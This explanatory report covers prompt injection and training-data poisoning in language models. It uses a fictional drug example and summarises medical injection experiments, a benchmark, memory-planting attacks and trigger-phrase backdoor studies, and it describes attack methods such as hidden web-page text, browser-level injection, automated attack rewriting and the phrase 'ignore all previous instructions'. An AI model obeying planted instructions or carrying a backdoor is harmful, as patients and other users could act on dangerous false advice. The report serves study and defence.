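# How prompt injection and unsanitised training data lead to bad model outputs and bad human decisions

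## How untrusted text reaches a model's answers and the people who use them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which fragment comes next. Chatbots, search assistants and AI agents (programs that let a model operate tools such as a browser or an email account) run on these models. A model's output depends on the huge collection of text its developer trained it on and the documents it reads while answering. Strangers wrote most of this text, and nobody has vouched for much of it.

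Prompt injection happens when a model processes text, such as a web page it has to summarise, and treats some of that text as an instruction, against the wishes of the user or the developer. Unsanitised training data is training text that nobody checked well enough to remove false, corrupted or planted material. Either can make an answer wrong, and a person who relies on that answer may then make a bad decision, for example about a medicine.

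### Weights and context window

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. The model uses these numbers to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

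The calculation uses billions of fixed numbers, called weights, and training sets their values. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer runs general text, much of it from the internet, through the model and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts each next token a little better. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as example answers that people wrote for the purpose. The model does not look anything up in its training text when it answers a question, so that text affects the answer only through the weights.

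The context window is all the text a model can use when it writes an answer. It holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and the conversation so far. In many products it also holds documents that the software fetched when the question came in (retrieval). Some assistants keep notes between conversations (memory) and load them into the window later. Outside text can therefore influence an answer through either the model's weights or its context window.

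### Instructions and data in one stream

When a patient asks an assistant about a drug, the model's context window may hold the developer's instruction to answer cautiously, the patient's question and several web pages, all in a single sequence of tokens. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) describes how the model processes that sequence. The model uses one embedding table for every token, so the word "take" becomes the same numbers whether the developer, the patient or a stranger typed it, and those numbers don't record who did. At each position, attention then computes a weighted sum over the text so far, which adds the contributions of trusted and untrusted text together. If a web page has any weight in that sum, it enters the calculation that produces the output, which is also what allows the assistant to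 summarise the page.

Developers use special markers to show where the system prompt ends, where the user's turn begins and which passages came from a tool such as web search. They also train models to rank these sources, with web content at the bottom, to be treated as information and never as instructions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the markers determine how a model represents these roles internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role markers and trained a simple classifier to tell the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening, using the open model gpt-oss-20b. Style affected the scores more than the markers did: passages in the style of the model's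 own reasoning scored 85% as "own reasoning" with the correct markers, 83% with no markers and 85% when everything was marked as the user's text. This was only one conversation, but Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in other models, and it has consequences for behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least role confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

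*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating instructions from data. It also found that putting instructions in the system prompt and data in the user's message was not enough to separate them. Those models are now old, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) still describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful practices that do not create a hard boundary.

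Pant and colleagues offer a proof that a model of this design cannot guarantee perfect protection from within. Part of the proof is a standard result about guessing. Suppose an observer must guess from the model's internal numbers alone whether a piece of text was trusted or untrusted, and each is equally likely. The best observer errs with probability ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identically distributed numbers and 1 if their numbers never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the best observer is wrong 5% of the time.

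For raw embeddings the overlap is obvious, since both kinds of text use the same words. Later stages of the calculation also take position and surrounding text into account, and there the proof assumes the overlap instead of deriving it. Pant and colleagues support this assumption by citing attacks that already work, so for models in use the theorem depends more on empirical evidence than its form suggests. The theorem also covers only whether a model refuses, calls a tool, reroutes a request or writes to memory. It does not cover a false sentence about a drug, although the description of the mechanism still applies to one.

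The term prompt injection dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had published examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 was asked to translate into French a sentence that contained an instruction to ignore the request and output something else. GPT-3 followed the instruction in the sentence. A day later, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name, after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Goodside's examples were direct injections, in which the user types the text into the conversation. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form, in which the text is in a page, file or message that the model reads for someone else. They found that when Microsoft's Bing Chat read the page open in a user's browser, it followed text on the page that the user could not see.

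Prompt injection has been compared to SQL injection, but it is harder to fix. SQL injection works when a program pastes a visitor's input into a database command. Programs can prevent it by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never executes the input. Willison hoped in 2022 for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current designs. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model has no internal distinction between data and instructions because it only predicts the next token. He thinks the problem may never be completely fixed.

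### One question by two routes

Suppose a man who takes blood-pressure tablets asks an assistant whether he can also take Tarvoxil, a fictional painkiller. The correct answer is no, because the combination is dangerous.

The assistant runs a search and fetches four pages, one of them from a shop that sells Tarvoxil. The page contains an ordinary product description and a hidden instruction for AI systems to describe the drug as safe with all blood-pressure medicine. The software converts the page to plain text, and the instruction enters the model's context window with the rest of the text. If it influences the answer more than the other text does, the man reads that the combination is safe. He may open the page to check, but he will see only the product description.

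In this version of the example, the model answers without searching. Two years earlier, somebody posted a few hundred articles and forum comments claiming that Tarvoxil goes well with these tablets, and a developer collected them for pretraining. None of them contains instructions. Training adjusted the model's weights to predict these sentences along with the rest of the data, and little of that data countered the claim because hardly any other document mentions the drug. The model now repeats the claim as fluently as it would a correct answer, and the user has no source page to check.

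This is called data poisoning if the people who posted the claim wanted to change what models do, and contamination if they were mistaken. The patient gets the same answer either way. Poisoning can also create a backdoor, which is a behaviour the model learns in training but shows only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, the model might answer the Tarvoxil question correctly unless someone phrases it in a certain way.

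In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular training dataset. They found that replacing just 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors. Their supplement shows that specific medication names are among the rarest of the medical terms they counted in The Pile. An attacker could plausibly need less false text to target an obscure drug than a common one, though the counts alone do not establish this.

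### Instructions, false content and invention

The retrieved page could also contain no hidden line and just state, falsely, that the combination is safe. If the model repeats this, it has done what its developer built it to do, but with bad material, and the fault is of the same kind as a false claim learned in training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes planted documents of this sort as indirect prompt injection in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, because an outsider has tampered with something the model will read, as with a hidden instruction. That grouping makes sense for a taxonomy of attackers, but it blurs a difference that matters for wrong answers, because a filter that removed every instruction from the shop's page would leave the false sentence in place. Unlike a hidden line, though, the false sentence is visible to the patient, who could doubt it.

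Models also produce falsehoods that nobody planted and no document contains. Greshake and colleagues list made-up facts among the known faults of these systems and point to factual mistakes that search chatbots made without any adversarial text. A lawyer who files a brief citing court decisions that a chatbot invented has relied on this kind of error. No untrusted source caused the harm, so such cases are not evidence of prompt injection or bad training data.

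It is often impossible to tell from the output alone whether a sentence like "you can take both" came from a hidden instruction, a false article or neither. Telling these apart requires a control, in which the same model answers the same question without the suspect text.

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested both malicious prompts and poisoned training data against controls. They gave models real patient notes and counted how often the models recommended a dangerous drug combination. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so for 1.00% of the notes with a normal prompt and 61.19% with a malicious one. After fine-tuning on poisoned examples, it did so for 60.20% with a normal prompt. After fine-tuning on clean examples, the rate was 0.50%, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the increase.

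PMC-Llama 13B, a small medical model, behaved differently from the others in the study. It went from 2.50% to only 11.44% under the malicious prompt but to 74.13% after poisoned fine-tuning, and Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to its poor grasp of instructions in a prompt. Poisoned training data can therefore affect a model that follows instructions too poorly for an injection to work well. The results show how far bad text can move an answer once it is in place, but they are a limited guide to the patient's case because the researchers wrote the malicious prompts themselves instead of hiding a line in a retrieved page, and they poisoned fine-tuning, where the developer chooses the data, instead of pretraining.

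### How the routes differ in practice

Getting text into a model's context window takes no special access. It requires what NIST calls resource control, the ability to change something the model will later read. A website owner has it, as does anyone who can email a person whose assistant reads the inbox. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV that a recruiter's system will score. In a 2026 sweep of an archive of the public web, Google found instructions to AI systems from pranksters, businesses promoting themselves and site owners who wanted to keep AI agents away.

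Attackers can also reach a model through its training data. In its general discussion of poisoning, NIST calls such attacks difficult to mount in the real world because they require control over the training process, but its chapter on generative models describes easier routes. Developers of large models collect text so widely that an attacker may only need to publish something online. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys a lapsed address controls what the next download from it contains. Fine-tuning data often comes from large numbers of human contributors, who could also add malicious text. Poisoning takes longer to work than an injected instruction, because a developer must collect the text, keep it through any filtering and train a model on it, whereas a hidden line on the shop's page can work as soon as an assistant fetches it.

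The shop's line affects only people whose questions bring that page into the model's context window. As NIST points out, these users are often the victims of indirect injection, whereas in direct injection the user is the attacker. A false claim about Tarvoxil in the model's weights can reach anyone who uses the model, including through other companies' products, but only when someone asks about Tarvoxil.

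A page stops influencing a model once it leaves the context window, and a new conversation normally starts without it. But Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that an injection copied into an assistant's memory could persist across sessions. A claim stored in a model's weights lasts as long as the model stays in service, and sometimes survives attempts to correct it. Researchers cited by NIST have found backdoors that persisted through later fine-tuning and additional safety training.

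The cause is also easier to find when the text was in the context window. The hidden line was in the model's input, so an operator who keeps full logs can search for it, even though the patient never saw it. When the error comes from a false claim the model learned in training, the log holds only an innocent question and a wrong answer. The text behind the error is somewhere in a training collection that experts cannot realistically read through, as Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe of medical data in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*. Few developers publish details of what they trained on. Goh and colleagues add that a hospital may mistake a defect of this kind for an attack on the running system.

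Standard exams are not much help in detecting a model trained on harmful data. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o fine-tuned on dangerous drug advice scored 80.2% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, against 80.8% for the version trained on clean data. The gap was wider on another test, PubMedQA, at 61.2% against 67.7%. A tester comparing the two versions might notice that difference, but a hospital normally has only one version.

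Deleting a page, blocking its site or clearing the assistant's memory removes the page from the context window, but the same line may also appear on other pages. NIST distinguishes two ways to remove the influence of unwanted records from a model's weights. In exact unlearning, the developer retrains the model without those records, either from the beginning or from a saved earlier version. In approximate unlearning, the developer adjusts the existing weights to cancel the records' influence. Exact unlearning takes more computation but gives a stronger guarantee, and both methods require knowing which records to remove.

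### From exposure to decision

For untrusted text to harm the man with the blood-pressure tablets, three things have to happen, and each needs its own evidence.

For untrusted text to affect someone, it has to enter the context window or training data of a system they use, which is called exposure. Counting hidden instructions on web pages helps estimate exposure, but the count may include pages that no assistant ever fetches, and those expose nobody.

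The text then has to change the model's answer. Experiments usually report this as an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model did what the attacker wanted, but studies define success differently. Yang and colleagues count cases in which the attack altered the model's original recommendation, while Ye and colleagues, in their test with agents, count uploads of a secret file. In most such experiments, the researchers put the text in the model's input themselves, so the rate assumes that the model sees it. That can make the rate look more alarming than it is. If one question in 10,000 brought a planted page into the model's context window (an invented figure) and the page changed the answer 60% of the time, six in every 100,000 answers would change.

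Finally, the wrong answer leads to a bad decision only if the man acts on it. If he calls his pharmacist before he takes anything, he has not made a wrong decision. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's advice and overlook evidence against it automation bias. Only trials with people can show how strong that tendency is with chatbots, because tests of a model don't measure what people do with its answers.

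## Experiments that inject instructions into a model's input

Researchers can measure how often an injected instruction changes a model's answer by adding one to the input and comparing the result with a control. Several groups have done this with medical questions, where a wrong answer can injure someone.

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) report what they believed was the first medical test of prompt injection, run between June and September 2024. They showed four models images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers and told the models, in the message or in lettering on an image, to say that the organ looked healthy. Some of the lettering was too small or faint for a person to notice easily. The share of answers that missed the cancer ranged from 17% (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 41% (Reka Core) without the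 instruction, and from 57% to 92% with it. All four models are long out of date, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

### Altered questions to medical chatbots

Lee, Jun and colleagues tested conversations instead of images in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (JAMA Network Open, December 2025). They wrote 12 scenarios in which a simulated patient describes a complaint and asks for treatment. They ran each scenario three times on each of three lightweight models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. That made 108 dialogues with an injection, and they ran another 108 without one.

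Every dialogue had six turns. After an opening complaint and a clinical assessment, the patient asked for treatment in the third turn, and the researchers' software added the injection to that message. The model made its main recommendation in the fourth turn. The patient then asked about safety, and the model gave follow-up advice in the sixth. An attack succeeded if the main recommendation was unsafe or contraindicated, meaning that the patient's condition or other medicines ruled it out.

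Five clinicians graded the scenarios by harm. At the moderate level, the attacker wanted the model to recommend red ginseng for conditions such as diabetes, where the main danger is a delay in proper treatment. The high level included ginseng for a cancer patient and the opioid oxycodone for a cough. The extremely high level included thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy, and the painkiller meperidine for a patient taking an antidepressant that interacts dangerously with it. At this level, the injection contained invented evidence, such as a fake meta-analysis or guideline. At the other levels, its wording was tailored to the patient's details.

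The injections succeeded in 102 of 108 dialogues (94.4%). GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave the unsafe recommendation every time, and Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36 dialogues. Half of the six failed attacks came from the thalidomide scenario, where Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend the drug in all three runs. Without injections, the models made an unsafe recommendation in 4 of 108 control dialogues (3.7%).

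For the extremely harmful scenarios, Lee and colleagues report a success rate of 91.7%, or 33 of 36 dialogues. However, they list five scenarios at that level, which makes 45 dialogues, and the refusals they describe fit 42 successes out of 45, or 93.3%. They report 93.3% for the high level, so they probably swapped the two results. Either way, the rates cannot show whether models become more careful as the danger grows, because the style of attack changed along with the level of harm.

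At the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety, the models still gave the unsafe advice in 75 of the 108 injected dialogues (69.4%). Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite did so in 31 of its 36 dialogues, GPT-4o-mini in 30 and Claude 3 Haiku in 14. These counts need to be compared with a control. In the opioid scenarios, bad advice persisted in 18 of 36 injected dialogues, but the models also gave mildly inappropriate opioid advice at that turn in 10 of 36 dialogues with no injection.

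In October 2025, the researchers tried a refined attack on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were flagship models at the time. They used only the thalidomide scenario and ran it five times per model. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in four. No model recommended it in any of its five control runs.

Fourteen successes in 15 attempts show that the attack can work on a flagship model, but five runs of a single scenario are too few to estimate how often. A model that followed the injected instructions only half the time would still follow them in all five runs in about 3% of such tests. The researchers also improved the attack and moved it to the start of the conversation after testing Claude 3 Haiku, which always refused to recommend thalidomide, so the results do not show that Claude had become more vulnerable by Claude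 Sonnet 4.5.

All these attacks assume that the attacker can change the patient's message before it reaches the model. For the flagship test, Lee and colleagues simulated malicious code in the patient's browser, such as a compromised extension might contain. The patient sees only the question she typed, but the model receives it with hidden instructions in front. This attack is hard to classify as direct or indirect injection because the instructions arrive in the user's turn, which developers train models to trust more than a web page, but the user is the victim.

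94.4% is not the chance that an ordinary user gets dangerous advice, because an attacker would first have to get malicious software onto her device or break into the app she uses. Software with that much access might also be able to change the reply on her screen without influencing the model. Lee and colleagues point out that attackers can also reach models through retrieved documents, but they did not test that route.

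### Obeying an instruction and causing harm

Suppose the hidden line on a shop's page tells an assistant to start its answer with the shop's slogan. If the assistant does so and then correctly warns the patient about the drug, the injection has worked without harming anyone. Conversely, a polite, well-organised answer with all the usual disclaimers can contain a dangerous dose.

When Clusmann and colleagues scored their results, they counted some answers as harmless even though the model had obeyed the injected instruction. These answers reported no abnormalities but added that the model had ignored them as instructed. A doctor who read the answer would therefore know that something was wrong.

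Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) presented the Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark (*MPIB*), a set of 9,697 test cases for measuring clinical harm. In 644 cases the attack is in the user's question, and in 582 it is in a document that the model receives as if a search had retrieved it. The rest are ordinary or deliberately vague medical questions, which help show whether a model refuses too often. A second language model scores each answer for severity from 0 (safe) to 4 (catastrophic).

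The benchmark's attack success rate is the share of attacked cases with a severity of 2 or more, and its Clinical Harm Event Rate is the share with a severity of 3 or more. Lee, Jang and Choi treat the attack success rate as a sign of compliance, but they calculate both rates from the same severity scale. The two rates therefore distinguish severe harm from milder harm, and neither directly measures whether the model obeyed the injected instructions.

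They tested 13 open models. These are the results without any added defence:

| Model | Attack success, direct | Severe harm, direct | Attack success, retrieved | Severe harm, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 80.6% | 70.1% | 60.9% | 12.5% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 79.1% | 68.7% | 59.4% | 1.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 77.6% | 65.7% | 53.1% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.1% | 76.1% | 57.8% | 20.3% |
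| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.0% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 83.6% | 64.2% | 64.1% | 9.4% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 89.6% | 71.6% | 71.9% | 15.6% |
| MedGemma 4B | 95.5% | 88.1% | 64.1% | 21.9% |
| MedGemma 27B | 74.6% | 67.2% | 56.2% | 26.6% |
| Meditron 7B | 100.0% | 98.5% | 82.8% | 54.7% |
| Meditron 70B | 97.0% | 94.0% | 81.2% | 53.1% |
| MMed-Llama 3 8B | 97.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 64.1% |
| BioMistral 7B | 98.5% | 94.0% | 59.4% | 39.1% |

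When given retrieved documents, Qwen-2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and BioMistral 7B all had an attack success rate of 59.4%, but their rates of severe harm were 1.6%, 37.5% and 39.1% respectively. A hospital that compared these models by attack success alone would think them equally risky.

Lee, Jang and Choi suggest that the stronger models often adopted the planted document's framing or cited it, but had enough medical knowledge to avoid making a dangerous recommendation. Direct attacks, by contrast, often demanded a specific treatment or dose, so a model that complied usually caused severe harm.

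The last six models in the table have extra medical training, but with retrieved documents they caused severe harm in 21.9% to 64.1% of cases, compared with 1.6% to 37.5% for the general-purpose models. Medical training may not be the reason for this difference, because some of the medical models, such as Meditron, are older than the general-purpose models.

Every model caused less severe harm when the attack was in a retrieved document than when it was in the question. The paper's results do not support the opposite claim in its introduction. Training models to rank the user's words above retrieved text may explain the difference, but the two sets of cases also differ in other ways. The direct attacks use exam questions about individual patients, while the retrieved ones use questions from research papers, such as whether certain immune proteins play a role in epilepsy. Wrong answers to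 the research questions may be less dangerous. The benchmark's quality check also placed only 94 of the 582 retrieved attacks in its strict tier.

Many of the planted documents exaggerate evidence, present outdated advice as new or change a dose, without giving the model an order. The retrieved results therefore mix injected instructions with false content, and the benchmark does not report the two separately.

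The numbers are also less precise than the table suggests. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 67 direct and 64 retrieved cases, so Qwen-2.5 32B's 1.6% would be a single answer. The judge, Qwen-2.5 72B, was also one of the models tested. Lee, Jang and Choi checked the judge against 300 cases with expert-validated labels, split into two halves. It caught 75% of the most severe cases in one half and 91% in the other. As in most such experiments, the rates for retrieved documents apply only if the model sees the planted text.

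### Planted memories

An injection can affect later conversations if it reaches the assistant's memory. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that make an assistant save a false note about its user. The attacker controls only a document, web page or similar item that the user gives the assistant. The attacker cannot see the assistant's memory and takes no part in later conversations.

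This attack works only if the assistant saves the false note, the memory software selects it in a later conversation, and it changes what the assistant says or does. Pulipaka and colleagues measured each step on six models from 2026. They used 500 attack goals about conversation, such as a false preference for a brand, and 200 about actions, such as where to upload files. For the later steps, they took 400 of these goals, placed the false notes among harmless ones and started new conversations without the original document. Half of the new requests were close to the note's subject and half were unrelated to it.

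The table shows how often each model saved the false note when it managed its own memory, and how often the note influenced a later session once it was in the context window.

| Model | Note saved (conversation / action goals) | Conversations influenced (close / unrelated) | Agent tasks influenced (close / unrelated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% / 97.0% | 42% / 0% | 83% / 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% / 91.5% | 54% / 0% | 79% / 13% |
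| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% / 6.5% | 69% / 2% | 60% / 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% / 67.0% | 83% / 5% | 89% / 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% / 81.0% | 78% / 5% | 82% / 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% / 88.5% | 85% / 6% | 80% / 11% |

False notes work better when their subject is close to the user's request, partly because the memory software looks for relevant notes. It selected 90% to 98% of the false notes when the request was close to their subject, but only 3% to 18% when it was not. Close notes also had far more influence once they reached the model. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute this to what they call contextual assimilation, in which the note looks like useful background, such as a preference or a constraint, and the model can follow it while still doing what the user asked.

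For example, an attacker might plant a note that the man with the blood-pressure tablets has taken Tarvoxil without trouble. If he asks about painkillers, the note looks like part of his medical history and using it seems helpful, but it has no obvious place in the answer if he asks for a pasta recipe.

No model did best at every step. GPT-5.4 saved almost every false note but let the fewest influence its conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 6.5% of the notes that concerned actions, but once the researchers put such a note into its context, it acted on the note in 60% of closely related tasks. The range of 60% to 89% in the paper's abstract covers only this last step, after a note has been successfully retrieved.

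Pulipaka and colleagues also estimated the success rate of the whole chain. When the later request was closely related to the note, the success rate ranged from 41.0% to 73.9% across models for conversations and from 3.0% to 66.0% for agent tasks. For unrelated requests, it never exceeded 5%. All these rates assume that the user gives the assistant the altered document.

To see whether the attacks worked outside the laboratory, the researchers tried 25 of them by hand on each of three assistants' public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false note in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. The researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in their own tests, so the trial shows that the weakness exists in real products but doesn't estimate how often such attacks would succeed.

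### A model with a fixed set of actions

A developer might try to limit the damage by preventing the model from writing free text. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) tested this idea in September 2026 on Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that only chooses from a list of actions and reports a probability for each. An attacker cannot make Jev take an action outside the list, but an action on the list can still be wrong.

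The experiments used 510 cases adapted from InjecAgent, an existing set of attacks on AI agents. In each case, Jev was given a user's request and the result of a tool it had already used, which contained the attacker's text. In the main tests, Jev could finish the task, use the same tool again or choose the tool the attacker wanted.

The original attack text raised the probability of the attacker's chosen tool by 0.043 on average, but Jev selected that tool in only 9 of 510 cases (1.8%). When the text also demanded that Jev ignore all previous instructions, the average increase fell to 0.009 and Jev never selected the tool. The same addition strengthens attacks on some agents that write text, so an attack that works on one kind of model may not work on another.

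Wu and Lim then let an automated attacker use Jev's reported probabilities as feedback. It tried 24 rewrites of each attack and kept the ones that raised the target's probability. With the best version of each attack, the target's average probability rose from 0.043 to 0.084. The researchers ran each of these versions five more times and counted a success only if Jev chose the attacker's tool at least three times. By that rule, the success rate rose from 1.8% to 3.5% (18 cases).

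The goal in most of those 18 cases was to send out emergency services. Jev was often close to choosing that action before the automated attacker began its rewrites, so a small shift in probability was enough. The attack succeeded in only one of the 468 cases, out of 510, in which Jev started with a clear preference for a safe action and the attacker's text was only part of a longer tool result.

These rates are far below those for the chatbots, but they do not prove that Jev is safer. Wu and Lim tested one version of one product and did not run the same cases on models that write text. They also measured only Jev's next choice, not whether the harmful action would have gone through. A model like Jev could not answer the patient's question about Tarvoxil in its own words, but it could still choose badly from a list someone else had written.

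### Why success rates differ so widely

Published success rates for prompt injection range from under 2% to nearly 100%, partly because models differ. In *Too Easily Fooled?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) put instructions to give a wrong answer into PDF files of very simple sums. GPT-4o usually followed the instructions, even when they were in white text on a white page. DeepSeek-V3 mostly ignored the white text but often followed the same instructions in black. Three models that reason at length before answering largely resisted the white text. The study used only four short question sheets, which is too few to rank the models.

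The software around a model also affects whether an attack works. When Guo and colleagues showed the models screenshots of two of the PDF files, none could see the white text, so that attack depends on software that extracts text from the file. Pulipaka and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 saved nearly every false note when they presented documents and memory in the style of OpenAI's products, but saved fewer when they copied the style of Anthropic's or Google's. The rate measured for GPT-5.5 therefore depends partly on which company's products the researchers imitated.

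The studies also differ in how much of the input the attacker controls. Lee and colleagues let the attacker control the user's own message, which is a strong position but hard to reach. In the Jev study, the attacker could change only one part of a tool result. After the 24 rewrites, attacks succeeded in 5 of 30 cases where the attacker's text made up most of the result, but in only 13 of 480 where it sat inside a longer one. The second group may be a better guide to what happens when a patient searches the web, because a typical page would share the context window with other pages, although nobody has tested Jev on such searches.

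Researchers can also get very different rates from the same answers, depending on how they score them. In Clusmann and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o missed 89% of the cancers with the injected instruction and 22% without it. They defined attack success as the difference, 67 percentage points. Lee and colleagues reported the raw rate of 94.4%, which would fall to 90.7 points if they subtracted their controls. Subtracting the controls makes a larger difference when the model often makes the mistake without an injection. The rate also depends on the severity threshold, as the benchmark results for Qwen-2.5 32B show, and on whether researchers count only cases in which an earlier step succeeded.

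The attacker's effort before the test often gets less attention than the final success rate. Pulipaka and colleagues compared two ways of planting a false note in GPT-5.4's memory. The simple method hid the note in a fake user review and worked in 3.0% of cases that concerned conversation. The other method used one model to write attack texts and a second to criticise the failures over many rounds, and the resulting attack worked in 99.4%. Someone who tested only the fake review might have concluded that GPT-5.4 was almost immune.

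Repeated attempts can also raise the success rate. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten will succeed about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real attempts are rarely independent, because the same model may resist every version of an attack in one situation and be easy to attack in another. Wu and Lim checked their attacks at four points during the rewriting, and 491 of the 510 cases did not meet their standard for success at any of the four.

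## Experiments that put bad data into training

Researchers test the effects of bad training data by putting bad text into a dataset, training a model on it and comparing its answers with those of a model trained on clean text. Training a model costs far more than adding a line to a prompt, so they use models smaller than the leading commercial ones or change only a late stage of training.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

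In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models from scratch to test whether an attacker must control a certain percentage of a model's pretraining data to poison it, as researchers had assumed. That assumption made large models look harder to poison than small ones, because developers train large models on more text.

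The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). The researchers trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, which uses computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random and ran every combination three times.

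The poisoned documents created a backdoor with a harmless effect. Each one contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, so a model that learned the pattern would write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The researchers measured how random the output was using perplexity, which is higher when the tokens in a text are harder to predict. A perplexity of 50 is equivalent to guessing among 50 equally likely tokens at each step. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

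At all four model sizes, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the trigger work, but 100 were not. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every size, and the models wrote normal text without it. Charts from Anthropic, which took part in the study, show that 250 documents produced an increase of about 240 in the 600-million-parameter model and between 400 and 500 in the two largest. The larger models were therefore no harder to poison, although the poisoned documents made up a much smaller share of their training data.

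The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. The 600-million-parameter model normally trained on 12 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it was 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%. The last column of the table shows how many documents an attacker would need if the share had to stay at 0.0035%. The bottom row extrapolates to a dataset far larger than any in the study.

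| Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed at a fixed 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 0.007% | 125 |
| 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |
| 15 trillion (not tested) | 0.0000028% | about 312,500 |

A larger dataset protects the model if the attacker needs to supply a fixed share of it, but may help the attacker if a fixed number of pages is enough. The developer collects text from more websites, which gives the attacker more places to publish the same 250 pages. But Anthropic points out that attackers were already limited mainly by whether they could get their text into a dataset at all. Someone who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer.

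Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5.0%. Runs that had processed the same number of poisoned samples had similar success rates, whatever the share. The samples worked less well when many fell in the same batch, the group of texts a model processes before each adjustment of its weights. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

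In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. An attack that fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages passed an 80% success rate somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

### Whether the backdoor lasts

Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests could also remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested whether their other backdoors survive further training, but did not test the gibberish backdoor.

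After Pythia had learned to switch languages, researchers trained it on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data. In another run, they gave the model five batches of pure poison near the end of a 143,000-batch schedule. Clean training weakened that backdoor but didn't remove it. The model also became better at ignoring phrases that resembled the trigger, which would make the backdoor harder to find by accident.

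Fine-tuning had a stronger effect. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. When all the poisoned examples came at the start, enough fine-tuning on clean data afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. They also imitated safety training on a small scale for the language backdoor, using German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and longer training brought it almost to zero in Pythia.

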